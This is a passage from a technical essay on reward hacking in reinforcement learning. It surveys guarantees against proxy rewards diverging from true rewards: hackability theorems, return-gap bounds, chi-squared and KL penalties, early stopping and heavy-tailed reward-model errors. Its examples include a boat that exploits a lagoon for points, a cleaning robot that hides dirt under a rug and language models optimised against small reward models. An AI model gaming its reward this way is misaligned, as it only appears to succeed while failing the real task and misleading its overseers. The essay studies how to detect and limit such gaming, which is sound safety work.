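Turner has become less confident that models won't come to value reward. In 2022 he argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning starts, so he no longer endorses that argument. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. Even if he is right, a designer will still have to worry about the right-hand column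 of the table.

### Choosing among hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues, who proved the theorem, suggest that learned rewards are perhaps best viewed as "auxiliaries to policy learning" rather than as specifications to optimise. Turner, who compares reward to a chisel, takes much the same view. They differ on how to handle mistakes in the reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend caution because an optimiser might find them. In *Inner and outer alignment*, Turner calls the search for an "extremely hard to exploit" objective a red herring, and would instead study how particular rewards shape particular networks.

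In a dialogue in Turner's essay, an imagined opponent suggests that one exploitable objective can at least be less exploitable than another. Turner's character answers that, within the opponent's framework, such differences disappear in the limit of strong optimisation. But Turner rejects that limit as a description of training. In a finite run, making an exploit rarer or reducing its reward changes which updates the network receives, so on his view the differences should matter.

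The boat race illustrates this with two hackable proxies. The original gives 1 for finishing, 0 for idling and 2 for exploiting. Suppose a second gives 1, 0.4 and 0. It is hackable because equivalence requires idling to get exactly 0.5. Plain policy gradient leads to always exploiting on the original proxy and always finishing on the second. The theorem classes both as hackable, but someone who thinks of reward as reinforcement has good reason to prefer the second.

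Turner agrees that, other things being equal, designers should reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour, because doing so probably strengthens the right habits. He also agrees that for chess it is fine to reward winning and leave the details to training, since the rules define a win exactly. But he denies that the reward must give the right score to every plan a much smarter system could think of. A designer who agrees with him may still need to know which of the reward's mistakes the system will encounter, how often, and how much reward each mistake will earn.

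## How much reward error can be tolerated on a restricted set of policies

A designer who can't rule out every reversal can still ask how much a reversal could lower the true return. As shown earlier, the true return in the toy boat race equals the proxy return minus three times the probability of exploiting. If that probability is at most $\varepsilon$, a change that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by less than $3\varepsilon$, which is 0.03 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

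The rewards remain hackable, and the worst case comes close to the bound. Changing the probabilities of finish, idle and exploit from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.481, 0.509, 0.01) raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 0.501 but lowers the true return from 0.5 to 0.471.

### Bounding the gap between the returns

The same reasoning works in any environment. Write $D(\pi) = J(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the gap between the two returns, and suppose that it lies between $-d$ and $d$ for every policy in some set. For a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ within the set,

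$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \big[J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\big] + \big[D(\pi') - D(\pi)\big].$$

If the proxy return rises, the first bracket is positive. The second is at least $-2d$, so the true return falls by less than $2d$. This bound applies to the total change over a training run of any length, provided that the run starts and ends in the set and ends with a higher proxy return. The policy with the highest proxy return in the set therefore has a true return within $2d$ of the highest true return in the set.

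In the boat race the gap runs from $-3\varepsilon$ to 0, so taking $d = 3\varepsilon$ gives a bound of $6\varepsilon$, twice the direct result. Subtracting $1.5\varepsilon$ from every policy's proxy return changes no rankings and brings the two returns within $1.5\varepsilon$ of each other, which lowers the bound to $3\varepsilon$ and matches the direct result. A designer may also multiply the proxy by any positive number before measuring the gap. The bound therefore depends on how far the true return differs from the best-fitting linear function of the proxy return with positive slope. By Theorem 1, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on a set with volume only if this difference is zero for every policy.

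Small reward errors can add up to a large $d$. If each reward is off by at most $\delta$, the returns can differ by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, because the discounted visit counts sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of 0.01, $d$ can be as large as 1. A sharper estimate multiplies each error by the visit count of the state where it occurs, so a large error matters little if no allowed policy visits that state often.

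However, it is not enough for exploiting to be rare. If exploiting earned 2,000 proxy points instead of 2, a boat that exploited 1 percent of the time and otherwise idled would have a proxy return of 20. This is a higher proxy return than that of a boat that always finished, but its true return would be −0.01 instead of 1. Most of the loss in true return comes from not finishing.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small environment in which a designer can count the gap between proxy and true reward exactly. A robot earns proxy reward when a sensor stops registering dirt in a cell, and true reward when it delivers dirt to a bin. It can cheat by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. A cost counter adds one for each act of cheating, so the total proxy reward always equals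 the total true reward plus the cost. Capping the cost at $K$ would therefore guarantee a true total of at least the proxy total minus $K$ in every episode.

The agent that Osei trained on the proxy covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. A second agent, trained with a penalty on the cost and demonstrations of honest cleaning, covered none and delivered two, but was still carrying a third when time ran out. The experiment used one layout and a penalty instead of a hard cap, so it illustrates the identity without testing the guarantee. The identity requires a complete list of ways to cheat, and a designer with such a list could recover the true reward by subtracting the cost from the proxy.

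### Ignoring small or unlikely reversals

Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate version of hackability, in which a reversed pair of policies counts only if their true returns differ by more than some tolerance. If the boat exploits at most 1 percent of the time, its rewards are unhackable at a tolerance of 0.03. If every policy is allowed, the tolerance would have to be 2, the full range of true returns, because the boat could switch from always finishing to always exploiting.

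In a small environment, a designer can use linear programming to calculate the largest possible loss. The program searches the polytope of visit counts for two points with the largest drop in true return from the first to the second, provided that the second has at least as high a proxy return. The designer has to write down the true reward, or at least a list of candidates for it.

A tolerance excludes trivial reversals but still counts improbable ones. In the dishwashing example, solving climate change is so much better than washing dishes that the reversal exceeds any reasonable threshold, even though training will never encounter it.

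Skalse and colleagues' probabilistic version would address this by measuring how often the proxy puts two policies in the wrong order. For the boat, the proxy misorders two policies drawn uniformly at random from the whole triangle two thirds of the time. If exploiting is capped at 1 percent, the figure drops to about 1 percent.

But training doesn't draw policies uniformly. Once the boat has stopped idling, the policies training can reach differ only in how they split time between finishing and exploiting. The proxy ranks every pair of these policies backwards, so the share of misordered pairs is 100 percent, even though the rewards and cap haven't changed. The probabilistic version also counts a tiny reversal and a disastrous one equally unless the designer combines it with a tolerance.

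### Correlation under a reference policy

As described earlier, *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy, and considers only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward over the reference policy's visits. The paper uses this correlation, $r$, to bound the change in true return. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy, let $\sigma$ and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over its visits, and multiply all returns by $1-\gamma$ so that they are average rewards. Then

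$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the reference policy's visits, where $r$ is the policy's visit count for a state and action divided by the reference policy's count.

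One way to derive the bound is to scale both rewards to standard deviation 1 and split the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in proxy return must come from the true reward.

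For a boat that starts with a 0.495 probability of idling, 0.495 of finishing and 0.01 of exploiting, the correlation is about 0.83. Moving 10 percentage points from idling to finishing raises both returns by 0.1, and the bound guarantees a true gain of about 0.05. Switching to always exploiting raises the proxy return by 1.49. The bound allows the true return to fall by up to 1.63 in this case, and it falls by 1.49.

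This suggests training on the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If the right-hand side of the bound is above zero after training, the true return must have risen, but the theorem does not guarantee that training can achieve this.

The penalty differs from the KL penalty common in language-model training in two ways. First, it grows much faster when a rare action becomes common. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to certainty, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Second, it compares visit counts, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities state by state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly smaller insulin doses at each step looked close to the reference policy but took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot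 that answers a single prompt, the paper treats the two kinds of comparison as equivalent.

The researchers tested the penalties in the traffic simulation described earlier and four other environments:

- a pandemic simulation, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns;
- the diabetes simulation, where the proxy puts the price of insulin first;
- a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward;
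- a grid where a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
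| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on each proxy produced a policy worse than the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty on visits, the trained policy beat the reference policy in all five environments. With the usual penalty, it did about as well as the reference policy in the pandemic simulation and slightly worse in the diabetes one. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer could identify only by measuring the true reward.

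The correlation is hard to estimate from samples when exploits are rare. For the boat that exploits once in a million tries, the true correlation is about 0.99998, and the corresponding penalty on always exploiting is about 3, which outweighs the proxy gain of 1.5. But there is a 99 percent chance that a sample of 10,000 tries contains no exploits. In that case, the two rewards agree on every try, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the recommended penalty is zero.

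Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. The designer chooses the reference policy, and if that policy is very good, another can do worse without being harmful. A single threshold also can't distinguish a slight shortfall from a ruinous one.

### Repairing the reward against a reference policy

The corollary in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* covers only the reference policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward. When that optimal policy is unique and differs from the reference policy, the learned reward is unhackable on this set exactly when it passes the test in *Correlated Proxies*.

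The paper also gives a method for correcting a proxy. In each round, the method computes the best policy for the current reward and shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from that policy and one from the reference policy. It then trains a network to add a correction to the original proxy so that the corrected reward agrees with the person's preferences.

When the proxy ranks two trajectories in the wrong order, either reward could be wrong. The method assumes at first that the proxy gave too much reward to the worse trajectory. It discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory and to pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, then relaxes both restrictions in later rounds. In the boat race, it would tend to lower the reward for exploiting and leave the reward for finishing unchanged.

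Suppose the correction lowered that reward from 2 to 0.5. Finishing would then be the best policy under the proxy, as it already is under the true reward. The proxy would remain hackable on the full set because it would still rank exploiting above idling. A correction can therefore lead to the right final policy with much less information than a full ranking requires.

This guarantee is useful only if training reaches the optimum. A run that stops early, or gets stuck as some of the runs described earlier did, may produce a policy that nobody compared with the reference. A policy can also beat a poor reference and still be poor.

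### Stopping before the true return falls

A designer can restrict the path that training takes instead of the final policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* studies runs in which the true return rises and then falls as training continues to optimise the proxy. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The researchers generated small environments with up to 512 states, drew two random rewards for each, and blended them into a series of increasingly inaccurate proxies. The true return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. They explain this drop using the polytope of visit counts. An optimiser that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts in a straight line, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a wall of the polytope, it has to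 turn and follow the wall, which may lower the true return.

Their stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the rewards. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the direction in which the policy's visit counts are moving and the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. The true return's own direction is then at most $\varphi + \theta$ away from the movement, so the true return can't fall while this sum is 90 degrees or less. The proxy gain per unit of distance is $\cos\varphi$ times its maximum rate, so training should stop as soon as

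$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{maximum rate}.$$

The paper states the rule for angles up to 180 degrees, but it works only up to 90. The published pseudocode also reverses the inequality. In the original boat race the angle is 120 degrees, so even the first step away from equal probabilities lowers the true return, and stopping later would not help.

The rule does help with a more cautious proxy that gives 0.8 for finishing, 1 for idling and 0 for exploiting, at an angle of about 41 degrees to the true reward. From equal probabilities, steepest ascent first reduces the probability of exploiting to 0, reaching (0.44, 0.56, 0), where the true return is 0.44. The rule stops training there because the proxy gain per unit of distance drops from 0.75 to 0.14, below the threshold of 0.49. Further training would move along this boundary until the policy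 always idles, with a true return of 0.

If the proxy instead gave 1 for finishing and 0.8 for idling, the rule would stop training at (0.56, 0.44, 0), even if the designer knew the exact angle, which is now about 19 degrees. Further training would have raised the true return from 0.56 to 1. The rule would let training continue only if the designer could show that the angle was below about 11 degrees.

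In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost less when the proxy was close to the true reward. The paper suggests estimating $\theta$ from the data behind a learned reward or from expert judgements of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may provide no protection. The rule also requires estimates of visit counts, which are noisy and take a lot of computation in large environments.

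### Low average error

A learned reward usually comes with a measure of its average error on test data, but a low average error can guarantee very little about the policy that maximizes that reward. In the boat race, if the data come from the boat that exploits once in a million tries, the proxy's average error is 0.000003. Yet the proxy's optimal policy is always to exploit, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

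Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) states. According to Marklund and colleagues, that paper measures regret as a policy's shortfall from the best policy, divided by the difference between the best and the worst. On this scale, the exploiting boat has a regret of 100 percent.

Average error on the data becomes informative when the designer also limits how far a policy's visit probabilities can exceed those in the data. If each probability is at most $C$ times its value in the data, the policy's average error is at most $C$ times the average error on the data. For the boat, a factor of 10,000 would let the policy exploit the reward error 1 percent of the time, giving an average error of 0.03, which again equals the $3\varepsilon$ bound.

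For language models, $C$ can be very large even when each token's probability changes only slightly, because the changes multiply across tokens. If training can raise every token's probability by 1 percent of its value, the probability of a 1,000-token answer can rise by a factor of about 21,000. If training can double every token's probability, the factor is $2^{1000}$.

### Heavy-tailed errors

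*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Some policies then have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

Their construction raises the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, for a fixed number $c$. These scores are above $t$, so they add at least $c$ to the average however large $t$ is. The divergence is roughly

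$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{score} > t)}.$$

Suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and let $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the average proxy reward rises by about 15 at a divergence of 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the logarithm in the divergence would grow about as fast as $t$ and the divergence would stay close to $c$, so a large gain would always require a large divergence.

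When the divergence is tiny, the true return can't change much as long as the true reward has light tails. For example, if true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of 0.0003 can change their average by at most about 0.012. Kwa and colleagues therefore use "catastrophic Goodhart" for a policy that does no better than the reference despite a huge proxy reward. Here $d$ is huge, so the $2d$ bound is useless, but the divergence limit still prevents a large loss.

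They also proved that gradually weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

This result relies on the errors being independent of true quality. Light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of quality can still cause problems if their size depends on quality. In one of the paper's examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1 and are zero elsewhere. Very high scores then come mostly from large positive errors on these middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true quality back to zero.

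To find out which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores on 16,000 pieces of text written by a language model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether its scores on 30,000 random token sequences were also light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one in 1 percent of its outputs would diverge from the language model by 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

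This search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare inputs with extreme scores. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as language models are optimised against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

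A designer could cap the reward to remove the heavy tail, but this distorts some tasks. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Even where the theorem applies, training may not find the bad policies, which are only one of many families of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more often increase both the reward and the divergence.

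### When a loss is a catastrophe

A bound on the loss doesn't indicate how serious the loss would be. Marklund and colleagues criticize hackability on similar grounds, arguing that we can know two rewards are hackable without knowing whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Measuring the shortfall from the best policy has a similar problem, since a policy can be far from optimal and still be useful.

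They propose a scale with two fixed points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the expected true return of a sequence of states unrelated to what people want, which they define using the simplest such distribution that a computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

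$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}).$$

A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so this outcome is catastrophic only for a very small $\eta$. In the building game Minecraft, replacing a city that people spent a long time building with random blocks would be catastrophic at $\eta = 1$. The worst possible outcome, in which a malicious agent builds whatever the designer hates most, is even worse. Marklund and colleagues leave it out of the scale because they are concerned with agents that do harm as a by-product.

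One of their examples is a grid where reward is high near one cell and low near another. People have already moved the state towards the high-reward cell and will keep doing so if nobody deploys the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0.

On this scale, the $2d$ bound implies that a policy can't become 0.1-catastrophic if $2d$ is at most 0.78, the policy is at least as good as the baseline before training, and training raises its proxy return while keeping it in the set. The bound must hold for every true reward the designer considers possible, because the two reference values average over the designer's uncertainty.

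Because the scale uses averages, it also gives the same score to a certain loss of 1 percent of the difference between the two values and a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. A designer especially worried about the second case would need a separate limit on its probability.

### What a designer has to show

A designer who wants to use a hackable reward has to show which policies training can produce, how much the proxy and true rewards disagree on those policies, and what keeps training within that set. Each guarantee assumes some of these things without proving them.

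| Guarantee | Policies it covers | What the designer must know about the error | What keeps training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2d$ bound | any chosen set | largest gap between the returns | not specified |
| Approximate unhackability | any chosen set | largest loss from a reversal | not specified |
| Probabilistic unhackability | policies weighted by how likely training is to meet them | share of misordered pairs | assumed in the weights |
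| Correlated proxies | policies that do only what the reference policy sometimes does | correlation under the reference policy | chi-squared penalty |
| Two-policy guarantee | the learned reward's optimum and the reference | which of the two is truly better | training must reach the optimum |
| Early stopping | the policies along one training path | upper bound on the angle | the stopping rule |
| KL penalty with light tails | the best policies under the penalty | error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward | the penalty, if training finds those policies |

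The $2d$ bound requires the fewest assumptions about the error, but the designer has to prove the most to use it. In the boat race, the designer could inspect episodes by hand. If the boat exploits the reward in at least 1 percent of episodes, there is at most a 5 percent chance that 300 independent episodes contain no exploit. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the current policy satisfies the 1 percent cap, provided that the inspector can recognise the exploit.

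An inspection of the current policy is not evidence about the policy that training will produce next. Regular inspections would probably catch the slow rise in exploiting under plain policy gradient, but not the jump that a sampled natural gradient can make in a single update. The designer would have to adjust the inspections to the algorithm or enforce the cap on exploiting outside the network, for example by blocking the entrance to the lagoon in all but 1 percent of races.
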